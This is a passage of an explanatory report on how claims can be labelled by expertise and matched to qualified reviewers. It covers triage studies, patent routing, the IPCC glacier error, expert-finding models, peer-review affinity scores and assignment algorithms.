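| Actor | Bar association | 0.02 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The domain vector is the average of these shares, weighted by probability, which comes to 0 for politics, 0.78 for sports and 0.22 for films. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of names, but many combinations give the same shares, so DOCS can keep running totals instead of listing them all. With up to 20 candidate pages per name, it labelled each of four sets of tasks within a minute, while listing every combination took more than a day.

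On a set of tasks about basketball, cars, films and mountains, DOCS chose the right field over 95% of the time. On two sets of more varied questions, its accuracy was over 20% better than that of methods that learn topics from the wording alone. These tests counted only one field per task as correct, but DOCS sometimes detects two. For a question about who owns the Italian football club Atalanta, business and sports both scored highly. Zheng and colleagues left measuring how well DOCS detects two fields to later work.

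The 22% for films shows the limits of the approach, since counting championships requires no knowledge of films. DOCS detects the subjects associated with the names in a task. For the fifth hydrogen claim, it would find gas, heating and emissions, but the vector would not show that the reviewer has to compare the energy content of two gases.

### Accuracy in medicine

The largest recent tests come from medicine, where hospitals have to choose a specialty for each patient. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Each model received the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and chose one of 15 destinations listed in the prompt. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the hospital's doctors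 67.1% of the time, excluding invalid responses such as the names of clinics that do not exist. Invalid responses made up between 2% and 10% of cases, depending on the model.

Accuracy varied widely between destinations. The researchers measured it with the F1 score, which is 1 if a model sends all the right patients to a clinic and no others. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.85 for paediatrics, but only 0.19 for the shock room, which takes especially serious cases, and 0.24 for the fast track, which takes especially minor ones. The list of destinations therefore mixed medical field with urgency. A patient having a heart attack, for example, could reasonably go to either cardiology or the shock room. An expertise label should avoid this problem by recording field and difficulty separately.

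The score for orthopaedics was only 0.02, so the models' labels and the hospital's may have been based on different definitions of what the clinic treats. Field names can cause similar confusion. The prompt offered "Pathology" where the results refer to internal medicine, probably because the Greek name for internal medicine resembles the English word. In English, a pathologist usually examines tissue samples. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a confusing list of fields would still be a problem.

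Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage*, had models name three specialties for each of 2,000 hospital cases. Given only personal details and symptoms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 78% of its suggestions right, and at least one of the three was right in 88% of cases. The hospital records did not contain the correct specialties, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet also inferred those from the patients' final diagnoses, which means the scores partly measure consistency between the model's own answers. Four clinicians reviewed a subset.

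Gaber and colleagues also point out that symptoms often fall under several specialties, and that doctors reached the final diagnoses only after tests and sometimes days of observation. A claim can also need several kinds of expertise, and this may become clear only once someone starts checking it. For example, a lawyer checking the gas rules may discover that they depend on the type of steel in the pipes. Reviewers should therefore be able to correct a label after they start work.

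### Labelling the kind of check

DEER also labels claims by where their evidence can be found. Some claims have their own citation, some depend on a citation earlier in the report, and the remaining types have no outside source to check. Han and colleagues compared the automatic labels with those of expert annotators. The F1 score, out of 100, was between 59 and 69 for choosing among all six types, and between 79 and 81 for deciding only whether a claim could be checked against a source.

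In one example, a report about solar panels cites a source for their efficiency and then states, without a source, that they can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. DEER labels the hurricane claim as unsourced and does not check it further. This is sensible for checking citations, but it would be a serious mistake in expert review, because a structural engineer should see an unsupported claim about hurricane resistance.

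*ProvenanceTrace* uses a simpler rule and applies its stricter automatic checks only to claims that contain numbers or are critical to a financial decision. The paper reports no accuracy figure for this routing. The rule would not help much with the hydrogen answer. The headline claim contains a number, so it would go to the checks of value, unit and scale. Those checks might wrongly accept a source stating that the blend is 20% hydrogen as support for a 20% cut in emissions, since both figures are percentages.

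### What a wrong label costs

Suppose that the right reviewer judges a claim correctly 90% of the time and the wrong one 60% of the time. If L is the share of claims with the right label, the share of correct verdicts is:

0.9 × L + 0.6 × (1 − L) = 0.6 + 0.3 × L

When 90% of labels are accurate, 87% of verdicts are correct, and when 70% are accurate, 81% are correct. At the 67% agreement of the best model in the Greek study, 80% of verdicts would be correct. A ten-point drop in label accuracy lowers verdict accuracy by only three points, because reviewers without the right expertise still often reach the correct verdict.

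The loss grows when an answer has several claims. If errors are independent, all five verdicts on the hydrogen answer will be correct 59% of the time with perfect labels, 50% with 90% accurate labels and 35% with 70% accurate labels.

The calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the wrong reviewer does equally well on every claim. Labels are most likely to be wrong for claims that look easier than they are, and those are also the claims that mislead outsiders. A reviewer who treats the fifth hydrogen claim as simple arithmetic will approve it nearly every time, so their accuracy on that claim is close to zero. But a reviewer who notices the mismatch can send the claim back, in which case the harm is mostly delay, though that can also be substantial.

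### Routing at the US patent office

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has years of experience matching patent applications with examiners who understand the technology. It uses codes from a detailed hierarchy of subjects. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of A23G 9/086. The "A" stands for human necessities, "A23" for the treatment of foods and "A23G" for a group that includes ice cream. The full code covers machines that make batches of ice cream in a rotating container.

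In patent law, a claim is a statement of what the applicant wants exclusive rights to. An application can have dozens of codes, but only those for claimed subject matter, which are marked C-star, affect the routing. An algorithm compares these codes with the applications that each examiner has handled before, and considers other factors such as the application's age. This avoids one weakness of DOCS, because a technology that the application merely mentions does not influence who examines it.

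The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began using this system in October 2020. Some examiners complained that they were receiving applications they were not qualified to examine, and in August 2022 the USPTO paused the transition and kept using its older codes. *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification and Routing* (2023), by the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, found that the two contractors who assigned the codes had average error rates of 19% and 27% between March 2021 and December 2022. Their contracts allowed at most 10%. The USPTO accepted the work anyway to avoid delaying examinations.

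Those figures count wrong codes, and there is no official figure for how many applications reached the wrong examiner. The office's goal was to "get the right application to the right examiner", but it did not measure whether it had succeeded. One official told the auditors that success is evident when an examiner does not try to have the application rerouted. This is a poor measure, because examiners complained that challenging a code took too much time, so some may have kept unsuitable applications.

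The auditors looked at 87,384 requested changes to codes, from parts of the office with many challenges. About one in ten had no explanation. Repeated challenges were uncommon, but 17 applications had more than four. On average, the last challenge to these applications ended 399 days after the first one ended. Examiners and supervisors sometimes removed a code and later restored it, and some applications went back to an examiner who had already had them. A system for routing claims could reduce such waste by requiring a reason for every return and showing it to the next reviewer.

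The USPTO also built an AI tool to assign the codes and add the C-star marks, but it halted the rollout of code assignment because of performance and technical problems, and kept only the marking. It hired a contractor in October 2022 to develop a better version. By June 2025, USPTO (2025) listed automatic classification among its current AI tools. The 2025 audit found that the office still had no specific, measurable definition of success for the tool.

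### The Himalayan glacier error

Sometimes a claim's place in a document determines who reviews it. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. This was badly wrong. The panel's many glaciologists worked on the volume about physical science, but the claim was in the chapter on Asia in a separate volume about the effects of climate change. According to MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010), the glaciologist Kaser said that if even one of those glaciologists had read that volume carefully, the error would have been caught.

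The chapter received more than 1,400 expert comments over two drafts. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the panel's procedures, reports that six experts reviewed the passage about glaciers in the first draft and none criticised it. In the second draft, it drew 12 expert comments, two of which concerned the error.

Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large Karakoram glaciers and cited research suggesting that they were growing. The writing team replied that it could not get the references and would consider them for the final version. David Saltz of Ben Gurion University pointed out that the glaciers disappeared by 2035 in one sentence but shrank to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year in the next. The team wrote, "Missed to clarify this one." Neither comment led to a change in the text.

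The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering these comments carefully and the review editors for not ensuring they did. It also criticised the handling of sources. The chapter cited a report by the conservation group WWF, and the date originally came from a *New Scientist* news story. The council suggested that the best reviewers for a chapter may sometimes be authors from the panel's other working groups. That would have helped here, although Fowler already knew the relevant research and her objection had no effect.

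Saltz objected to a contradiction that he could see by reading two consecutive sentences together, without any knowledge of glaciers. If a system had split the passage into claims and sent each to a different glaciologist, both might have missed it.

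## How systems find people who can judge a claim

Once a claim has an expertise label, the system has to find people who fit it. Computer scientists call this expert finding and treat it as a search problem, where the query describes a topic and the results are people instead of documents. For claim review, the query could be the claim, its label or both.

To find someone who can judge a claim, software needs some record of what people know. *A language modeling framework for expert finding* (Balog, Azzopardi and de Rijke, 2008) reports that early company systems asked employees to rate their own skills against a fixed list of keywords. Employees rarely updated their profiles, which soon went out of date. Later systems used documents that already connected people with topics, such as reports, emails and web pages.

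### Searching by profile or by document

*Formal models for expert finding in enterprise corpora* (2006), by the same three researchers, sets out two ways to use these documents. One builds a single profile of each person from all the documents connected with them, then compares the query with the profile. The other finds documents that match the query, then credits the people connected with those documents. Both rank people by the probability of the query's words, given the person:

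Profile model: P(query | person) = ∏ over words [ Σ over documents P(word | document) × P(document | person) ]

Document model: P(query | person) = Σ over documents [ ∏ over words P(word | document) ] × P(document | person)

P(word | document) is how often the word appears in the document, divided by the document's total number of words. P(document | person) is the document's weight among all documents connected with the person. The full versions also factor in how common each word is overall, so that one missing word does not reduce a score to zero.

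The formulas differ only in the order of adding and multiplying, but this can change who comes first. Suppose the query is "hydrogen pipes", and two engineers, Ada and Ben, have each written two reports:

| Report | Author | Share of words that are "hydrogen" | Share of words that are "pipes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | Ada | 10% | 0% |
| Water mains | Ada | 0% | 10% |
| Hydrogen in gas pipes | Ben | 6% | 6% |
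| Customer billing | Ben | 0% | 0% |

Each report gets half of its author's weight. In the profile model, each word makes up 5% of Ada's profile, so she scores 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and ranks above Ben, who scores 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. In the document model, Ada scores 0 because neither of her reports contains both words, so Ben ranks first with ½ × 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0018.

Ben is clearly the better person to ask whether the town's pipes tolerate hydrogen. The profile model has an advantage when the necessary knowledge is spread over several documents. For example, the fifth hydrogen claim, that the blend therefore cuts emissions by 20%, needs someone who understands both the energy in gases and emissions accounting, but who may never have written about them together.

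The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests for search software, added expert finding to its Enterprise track in 2005. Participants received a copy of the World Wide Web Consortium's website, including emails and personal homepages, plus a list of people and a set of topics. Their systems had to find the experts on each topic. Nearly all the systems in the first two years used some version of the profile model or the document model. The document model consistently did better than the profile model in the 2006 paper's experiments on this material.

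Both models rely on the assumption that people know about the topics their names appear with. Balog and colleagues acknowledge that the models do not specifically define what an expert is, and that the same method could find places or events. An assistant who schedules every meeting about hydrogen could therefore rank above the engineer who attends them. The 2008 paper also tests versions that count only the words near a person's name. These versions remove some accidental matches but would not lower the assistant's rank.

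Community question sites such as Stack Overflow have a similar problem, called question routing, which is choosing the users who should see a new question. Users vote on answers and the person who asked can accept one, so these sites have evidence that company archives usually lack. For choosing a reviewer, a history of well-received answers is more useful than a history of mentioning the topic. But votes can also reward speed or good writing, and a popular answer may be wrong.

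### Affinity scores in peer review

Large scientific conferences must match thousands of papers with reviewers, so their organisers use software to compute an affinity score for each paper and reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Paper Matching* (Charlin, Zemel and Boutilier, 2012) calls these suitability scores and uses them in a separate step to optimise assignments across the whole conference.

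The Toronto Paper Matching System, which major machine learning conferences have used widely, compares the words in a submission with those in each reviewer's past papers. It gives more weight to rare words through a formula called TF-IDF:

weight of a word = number of times it appears in the text × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing it)

In a collection of 1,000 papers, a word that appears in 500 of them, perhaps "gas", has a multiplier of log₁₀(2), or about 0.3. A word that appears in only 10, such as "embrittlement" (the weakening of steel by hydrogen), has a multiplier of log₁₀(100) = 2. The affinity score is high when the same heavily weighted words dominate both texts. The basic method needs no training or examples of good matches, but it misses a match when two people use different words for the same thing.

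Embeddings let software match texts by meaning instead of exact words. SPECTER, an embedding model for scientific papers, learns from citations which papers are related. To score a reviewer, the software compares the submission with each of the reviewer's papers, then combines the results, for example by taking the average or the highest similarity.

### How often the scores are wrong

Nobody has an objective list of who is an expert in what. One common test of reviewer-matching software hides a paper and checks whether the software ranks its author as a suitable reviewer, but recognising an author's own work is easier than finding someone else who understands it. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) instead collected ratings from 58 computer scientists, who each recalled five to ten papers by other people that they had read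 in the past year. They rated their own ability to review each paper from 1 (not qualified) to 5 (qualified to evaluate every aspect), in steps of 0.25. This produced 477 ratings of 463 papers.

The software then had to predict which of two papers rated by the same person that person was better qualified to review. Guessing would be wrong half the time. The 261 easy pairs each had one paper rated 4 or higher and one rated 2 or lower, while the 417 hard pairs each had two papers with different ratings of 4 or higher.

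| Method | Text used | Errors on easy pairs | Errors on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto system's method (TF-IDF) | Titles and abstracts | 20% | 38% |
| Toronto system's method (TF-IDF) | Full papers | 16% | 36% |
| ELMo, a general-purpose embedding model | Titles and abstracts | 30% | 43% |
| SPECTER | Titles and abstracts | 15% | 43% |
| SPECTER+MFR, with several embeddings per paper | Titles and abstracts | 12% | 40% |
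| Embedding model of the Association for Computational Linguistics | Titles and abstracts | 22% | 38% |

Even the best method got about one easy pair in eight wrong. On hard pairs, no method was much better than guessing. The sample is small and 40% of the participants came from Carnegie Mellon University, so the order of the methods is uncertain. The high error rates are a more reliable finding. In the published version, from 2025, a newer embedding model, Specter2, did best on titles and abstracts, and off-the-shelf language models did worse than the specialised methods.

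Another limitation of this test for claim review is that it compares how well one person knows two papers, while a system that routes claims has to compare how well two people know one claim. That is harder because two people's ratings, unlike one person's, may not be on the same scale. A cautious expert may give themselves a 3 where a confident novice would choose a 4.

### Keyword profiles in RATE

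In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected newer ratings that include some comparisons between people. They emailed researchers whose work resembled a recent AI paper and asked them to rate their familiarity with it on a five-level scale after reading the title and abstract. Each person received at most six papers. The resulting test set, LR-bench, has 1,055 ratings of 825 papers from 2024 and 2025, made by 406 researchers. The ratings provide 1,185 comparisons between papers but only 214 between people, because over three quarters of the papers have only one rater.

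The paper also presents RATE, a scoring method that addresses a weakness in combining similarities. For example, a specialist in text retrieval may have once co-authored a paper about graphs. If the software uses the highest similarity, that one paper can put the specialist at the top of the list for a new submission on graphs.

RATE builds one profile per reviewer. A language model extracts keywords from each paper the reviewer published in the past two years. The software joins the keywords into one list and keeps the duplicates, so a recurring subject counts for more than one that appears only once. An embedding model then compares the list with the submission's title and abstract.

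The embedding model learns from 3,000 examples that required no human ratings. A word-matching formula called BM25 ranks reviewers for a paper, or papers for a reviewer. The software treats the top result as a good match, and results with about a third or a tenth of its score as bad matches. The model learns to score the good match higher. BM25 can be wrong, and then the model learns its mistakes.

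RATE ordered 77.4% of pairs correctly on average across LR-bench and the earlier dataset, compared with 75.2% for the best existing method, a version of Specter2, and 71.5% for the Toronto system's method. For comparisons between two people, RATE led Specter2 by 76.9% to 74.1%, a difference of only about six pairs. Human judges also compared lists of three reviewers recommended by RATE and by the Toronto method for 100 papers. They preferred RATE's list 42% of the time and the Toronto list 8% of the time, and called the rest ties.

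General-purpose language models that scored each reviewer directly ordered only about 60% of pairs correctly. *RATE* attributes this to difficulty with close cases. Tied scores may also contribute, since a tie does not count as a correct order and these models did much better on a second measure that penalises only reversed pairs. Whatever the cause, scores that often fail to separate two candidates are little help in choosing between them.

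### Required expertise in MERIT

A reviewer may share many keywords with a paper and still not know its most important part. *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper that introduces a training algorithm and tests it on a standard benchmark. An expert on the benchmark and an expert on the algorithm could get similar affinity scores, although the algorithm expert is better placed to judge the main contribution.

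MERIT starts from a list of the expertise that a paper requires. A language model reads the title, abstract and introduction and writes three to six criteria. One or two of them are core criteria, with a weight of 5, and the rest have a weight of 3 or 4. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters, the assessor, learns to identify the necessary expertise itself, look for evidence of it in a reviewer's publications, and decide whether the reviewer is suitable. Another language model grades the assessor's work against the criteria:

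reward = consistency × coverage

Coverage is the weighted share of criteria that the assessor addressed, either by citing relevant publications or by noting that there were none. Consistency is 1 if the decision follows from the evidence and 0 otherwise. A reviewer counts as suitable only if there is evidence that they meet at least one core criterion and at least one other.

Suppose the fifth hydrogen claim had two core criteria, the energy content of gases and emissions accounting, and one secondary criterion with a weight of 3, the operation of gas grids. An assessor that addressed both core criteria but missed the secondary one would have a coverage of 10/13, or about 0.77. If its decision contradicted its evidence, the reward would be 0. The suitability rule is too lenient for this claim, because someone who knew about the energy content of gases and the operation of gas grids would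 pass without knowing anything about emissions accounting.

On 610 pairs from LR-bench, the trained assessor correctly predicted whether reviewers had rated themselves 4 or 5 71.6% of the time, up from 67.1% before training. Larger models tended to approve almost everyone when asked for a direct verdict. Qwen3.5-Plus accepted about 96% of the suitable reviewers, but only half of the people it accepted were suitable. A chatbot asked directly whether someone is qualified to check a claim would probably show a similar bias.

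The assessor is too slow to run on every possible pair at a large conference, so Yang and colleagues used it to label 26,870 pairs and trained a faster embedding model on those labels. The table compares this model with earlier methods on the same tests.

| Method | What it compares | How it learns | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto system's method | Words in the paper and in the reviewer's publications | No training | 70.0% |
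| Specter2 | Embeddings of the paper and of each publication | From citations between papers | 73.6% |
| RATE | The paper and a list of the reviewer's keywords | From word-matching scores | 76.9% |
| MERIT | The paper and the reviewer's most relevant publications | From the assessor's decisions | 77.8% |

MERIT leads RATE by less than one percentage point. When choosing between two people for the same paper, both systems were right 75% of the time, although MERIT's mistakes involved smaller differences in expertise. For claim review, MERIT's explicit list of requirements may be more useful than its small gain in accuracy, because the list resembles an expertise label and lets a person see why the software chose somebody.

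### Word matching in astronomy

The newer methods do not always perform best. Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues (2026) tested methods on 435 proposals for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory in *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers*. Each team had to name one of its members as a reviewer for other teams' proposals, which produced a pool of 379 reviewers. The researchers checked how highly each method ranked that member for the team's own proposal.

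TF-IDF placed the team member among the top 25 for 79.5% of proposals. The figure was 71.0% for a general-purpose embedding model, 70.3% for keywords that reviewers had chosen themselves, 63.4% for Specter2 and 51.5% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is an old model, but early trials with newer reasoning models gave similar results. Amado Olivo and colleagues argue that exact technical terms, such as "brown dwarf", distinguish subfields that embeddings represent as similar.

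Much of the gap probably comes from the test itself. People tend to reuse words from their earlier papers in a proposal, which gives word matching an advantage in finding the proposal's own team. The researchers also compared the scores with 4,350 ratings in which reviewers called themselves expert, intermediate or non-expert on other teams' proposals. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, TF-IDF scored 0.832, the general-purpose embedding model 0.827 and GPT-4o mini 0.811. Keywords that the reviewers had chosen from a list did worst, at 0.789, so the reviewers' publications were a better guide to their expertise.

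This comparison did not include RATE or MERIT. For a claim with distinctive technical vocabulary, word matching is a simple baseline that any more elaborate method should have to beat.

### What publications do not show

Nearly all conference reviewers publish papers, but many people who could check a claim do not. The best judge of whether the town's pipes tolerate hydrogen may be an engineer who has maintained them for 20 years and written only internal inspection reports. A search of scientific papers would find academics who study hydrogen in steel but have never seen the town's records. Professional licences, employment histories and completed projects would help find the engineer, though employers often keep such records private.

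Old publications can also misrepresent what somebody knows now. A lawyer who wrote about gas rules ten years ago may not have followed the changes since. The right time span probably depends on how quickly the field changes. RATE uses only publications from the past two years, which makes sense in a fast-moving field like AI but would exclude people in slower fields whose knowledge is still sound. Its developers also warn that the method may be unreliable for anyone with few publications. Stelmakh and colleagues found that the accuracy of the Toronto system's method stopped improving once a profile contained about eight recent papers.

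Shared words are especially misleading when a claim crosses fields. Stelmakh and colleagues warned their participants that simple software might send a hypothetical paper on information dissemination in social networks to a specialist in information theory, the mathematics of data transmission. The fifth hydrogen claim has the same problem. Many combustion researchers write about hydrogen blends and emissions, but they often mean emissions of nitrogen oxides, not CO2. Software that matches vocabulary would rank them highly, though some of them might never have calculated a town's carbon emissions.

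Self-ratings avoid some of these problems, since people know about their unpublished experience. But they depend on people recognising the limits of their own knowledge. The tests described here score software on whether it agrees with such ratings or finds an author, not on whether the chosen reviewers reach correct verdicts. A claim-routing system could measure this by occasionally sending reviewers claims with known answers and recording who gets them right. Developers can test verifier models in the same way.

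### From whole papers to single claims

The peer-review tests use whole papers or proposals, and the TREC tests use topics. A single claim gives the software much less text. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Stelmakh and colleagues varied how much text they gave the Toronto system's method. They measured errors on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and larger misjudgements count for more. The error was 0.33 with titles alone, 0.27 with titles and abstracts, and 0.24 with full papers, although the last improvement could be due to chance. A claim is about as long as a title, so a system that searches with the claim alone will probably make more mistakes than the published figures suggest.

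Adding the expertise label and the original question to the search would supply some of the missing information. Adding the whole answer could make the results worse, because most of the hydrogen answer is about pipes, rules and combustion, and including those words would return the wrong people for the claim about emissions.

An affinity score alone also cannot show that anyone in the pool is qualified. In the telescope study, Specter2 gave every proposal-reviewer pair a similarity of at least 0.75, while the highest TF-IDF score was only 0.50. The scores rank reviewers, but they aren't comparable across methods. If nobody available understands both gas energy and emissions accounting, the software will still rank somebody first. The system therefore needs a minimum standard that its developers have checked against real verdicts, and the person it selects needs an easy way to decline.

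## How claims are assigned to reviewers

An affinity score estimates how well one reviewer fits one claim. Assigning each claim to its highest-scoring reviewer can fail, because the same person may be the best fit for several claims but have time for only one. Conference organisers deal with the same problem for papers by choosing all the assignments together.

### The assignment problem

Suppose two reviewers have time for one claim each, and their affinity scores are as follows:

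| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The obvious method, assigning the highest score first, doesn't always give the highest total. Here it gives claim A to reviewer 1 and claim B to reviewer 2, for a total of 1.1. Swapping the claims raises the total to 1.6 (0.8 + 0.8), because reviewer 1 is only slightly better than reviewer 2 on claim A but much better on claim B.

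Large conferences use software that searches for the highest total. Let S(r, c) be the affinity of reviewer r for claim c, and let Z(r, c) be 1 if that reviewer gets that claim and 0 if not. The problem is then:

maximise Σ over all pairs S(r, c) × Z(r, c)

subject to:

- Σ over reviewers Z(r, c) = ℓ for every claim, where ℓ is the number of reviews each claim needs
- Σ over claims Z(r, c) ≤ k for every reviewer, where k is the most claims a reviewer can take
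- Z(r, c) = 0 for every pair with a conflict of interest

An engineer who sells hydrogen equipment would have a conflict of interest in reviewing the claim that the town's pipes tolerate the blend. A verifier model could also have a conflict of interest, for instance if it is a copy of the model that wrote the answer.

With thousands of reviewers and papers, a computer cannot try every combination. Letting reviewers take fractions of a paper during the calculation turns the task into a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The form of the constraints guarantees that at least one of the best solutions assigns only whole papers.

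Organisers may want to consider more than this formula includes. Aksoy, Yanik and Amasyali (2023) add that reviewers of grant proposals should be keen to read them and have equal workloads. Many conferences ask reviewers to bid on the papers they would like to review, and include the bids in the affinity scores.

### Protecting the worst-served claim

A high total can hide an item that has no suitable reviewer. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018), in *PeerReview4All*, give an example with three papers and three reviewers, who take one paper each:

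| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper a | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper b | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Paper c | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The highest possible total is 1.5, with reviewer 1 on paper a, reviewer 2 on paper b and reviewer 3 on paper c. But reviewer 2 knows nothing about paper b. If reviewers 2 and 3 swap papers, the total falls only to 1.45, and the lowest score rises from 0 to 0.2.

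The PeerReview4All algorithm is therefore designed to maximize the total affinity of the worst-served paper. This problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method always solves it quickly, so the algorithm approximates. It starts with no permitted pairs and adds them in order of decreasing affinity until every paper can have enough reviewers, so it permits weaker matches only when stronger ones aren't enough. It builds several assignments this way and keeps the one that gives the worst-served paper the highest total affinity. It then fixes that paper's reviewers and repeats the process for the rest, so that a paper no reviewer understands doesn't lead to worse matches for the others.

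On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine learning conference, the algorithm raised the lowest total affinity by 25%, from 0.12 to 0.15, and reduced the average by 2%. The paper also reports another team's test on a 2017 computer vision conference, where the standard method left at least one paper with a total affinity of zero. PeerReview4All raised the minimum to 0.77 and reduced the average by 6%.

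Higher affinity is useful only if it leads to better verdicts. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this with questions that have known answers. They paid 80 online workers to identify the countries of 60 flags from six regions. In each of 1,000 simulated rounds, two flags from each region stood in for papers, and a worker's affinity for them was the share of the region's other eight flags that the worker had identified correctly. Three workers judged each flag, and the majority decided.

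The majority was wrong 39.4% of the time with random assignment, 11.3% with the highest total affinity and 10.5% with PeerReview4All. Matching people to questions they were good at produced nearly all of the improvement, and protecting the flag with the weakest set of reviewers added little. That protection may add more in peer review, where expertise is less evenly spread. The affinity scores in this test came from correct answers to very similar questions, which are better evidence of expertise than a list of publications.

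A very weak match also sharply lowers the chance that all the claims in an answer get correct verdicts. Suppose the scores in the first table were probabilities of a correct verdict, and the reviewers' errors were independent. Both verdicts would be correct 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time if reviewer 1 took claim A, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time if reviewer 1 took claim B. When each claim gets one reviewer, a system can maximise this chance by using the logarithm of each probability as the score in the standard formula, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. But affinity scores are not probabilities, so the developer would first have to estimate each reviewer's accuracy from claims with known answers.

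### Groups that cover every part of a claim

Some claims need more than one kind of knowledge. The fifth hydrogen claim, that the blend cuts the town's heating emissions by 20%, requires an understanding of both the energy in gases and emissions accounting. Suppose three people are available and the system can choose two:

| | Energy in gases | Emissions accounting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engineer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
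| Gas engineer 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Emissions accountant | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A system that uses the averages will pick the two engineers, even though neither knows much about emissions accounting. It is better to score a group by its strongest member on each subject. By this measure, the two engineers score 0.1 on emissions accounting, while the first engineer and the accountant score 0.7. Both pairs score 0.9 on the other subject.

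*PeerReview4All* describes a 2008 method by Karimzadehgan and colleagues that follows this principle for papers with several subtopics. The method covered the subtopics better than one that compared each paper's text with reviewers' publications. *Constrained multi-aspect expertise matching for committee review assignment* (Karimzadehgan and Zhai, 2009) extended the idea to a whole committee, covering the subtopics of all the papers at once while staying within each reviewer's quota.

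A group of reviewers can cover every subject and still miss an error. The engineer may confirm that a cubic metre of hydrogen carries less energy than one of natural gas, and the accountant may confirm how the town counts its emissions, without either realising that the difference in energy changes the emissions calculation. They would probably have to talk to each other to notice this.

*Finding a Team of Experts in Social Networks* (Lappas, Liu and Terzi, 2009) describes a method for choosing a team that has all the necessary skills at the lowest communication cost. The method uses a network of people in which each link has a communication cost, which is low for two people who have often worked together. One version measures the cost between the two team members who are furthest apart in the network, and another adds up the costs of the cheapest set of links that connects all the members.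 Both versions are NP-hard, so the method relies on approximations.

Close colleagues may communicate well, but they may also share blind spots. One compromise is to have reviewers judge the simpler claims separately, then bring together a small team for a claim that combines several fields. Team members could each record a verdict before discussing the claim, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway them too early.

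### Random assignment

Reviewers who can influence their affinity scores can try to choose what they review. In at least one computer science community, investigators found that reviewers and authors had colluded to bid for each other's papers. Other reviewers may bid for a paper they dislike in order to reject it. In claim review, someone who works for a gas company could exaggerate their knowledge of gas regulation to be assigned the claim about the rules.

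*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes limiting the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The organisers choose the limit, for example 50%. The software then solves the standard assignment problem with probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, and uses those probabilities to draw a random assignment that keeps everyone within their workload limit.

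In the example with claims A and B, a 50% limit makes the two possible assignments equally likely, so the expected total is 1.35, 16% below the best possible 1.6. The loss is usually smaller in a large pool because several people may be good matches for the same item. Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on a reconstruction of a 2018 conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. With a 50% limit, the assignments reached 90.8% of the highest possible total affinity, and the computation took 41 seconds on average.

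They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the standard method, the reviewer whose publications were the eighth-best match for a paper never received it without bidding, but always received it by cheating. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The 50% limit reduced the eighth-best match's chance to at most one half. It slightly raised the chances of some very poor matches, because it spread each paper over more reviewers. Nobody can measure how much cheating the limit prevents at a real conference, because the cheaters there are unknown.

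A limit for each reviewer doesn't stop two friends from receiving the same paper and outvoting the third reviewer. The organisers can divide reviewers into groups, such as people from the same institution, and allow at most one from each group per paper. In the 2018 data, applying this rule to random groups of 15 caused no further loss of affinity. The rule also helps when everyone is honest, because colleagues' opinions may not be independent. Verifier models from the same developer could form a group for the same reason.

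Random assignment also makes it possible to estimate how well a different assignment policy would have worked. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, did this by giving each review a weight:

weight = probability of the pair under the new policy ÷ probability of the pair under the policy in use

For example, if a reviewer had a 25% chance of getting a paper and would have a 50% chance under the new policy, their review counts twice. The weighted average estimates the quality of reviews under the new policy. The method has no data on pairs that were impossible under the old policy, so the researchers calculated a range of plausible results for them. They assumed, among other things, that a reviewer who matches a paper at least as well as another reviewer in every respect will write a review that is at least as good. Where they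 could check this, it held in 76% to 80% of comparisons.

Saveski and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 workshop with 95 papers and to the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), with 8,450 papers. They measured quality mainly by the expertise reviewers reported after reading each paper. The workshop had given equal weight to bids and to the paper's similarity to the reviewer's publications. Raising the weight on similarity to 75–90% would have significantly increased the reported expertise. At AAAI, relying mostly on the subject areas people had selected would have made the matches worse, but the effect of relying even more on similarity was unclear.

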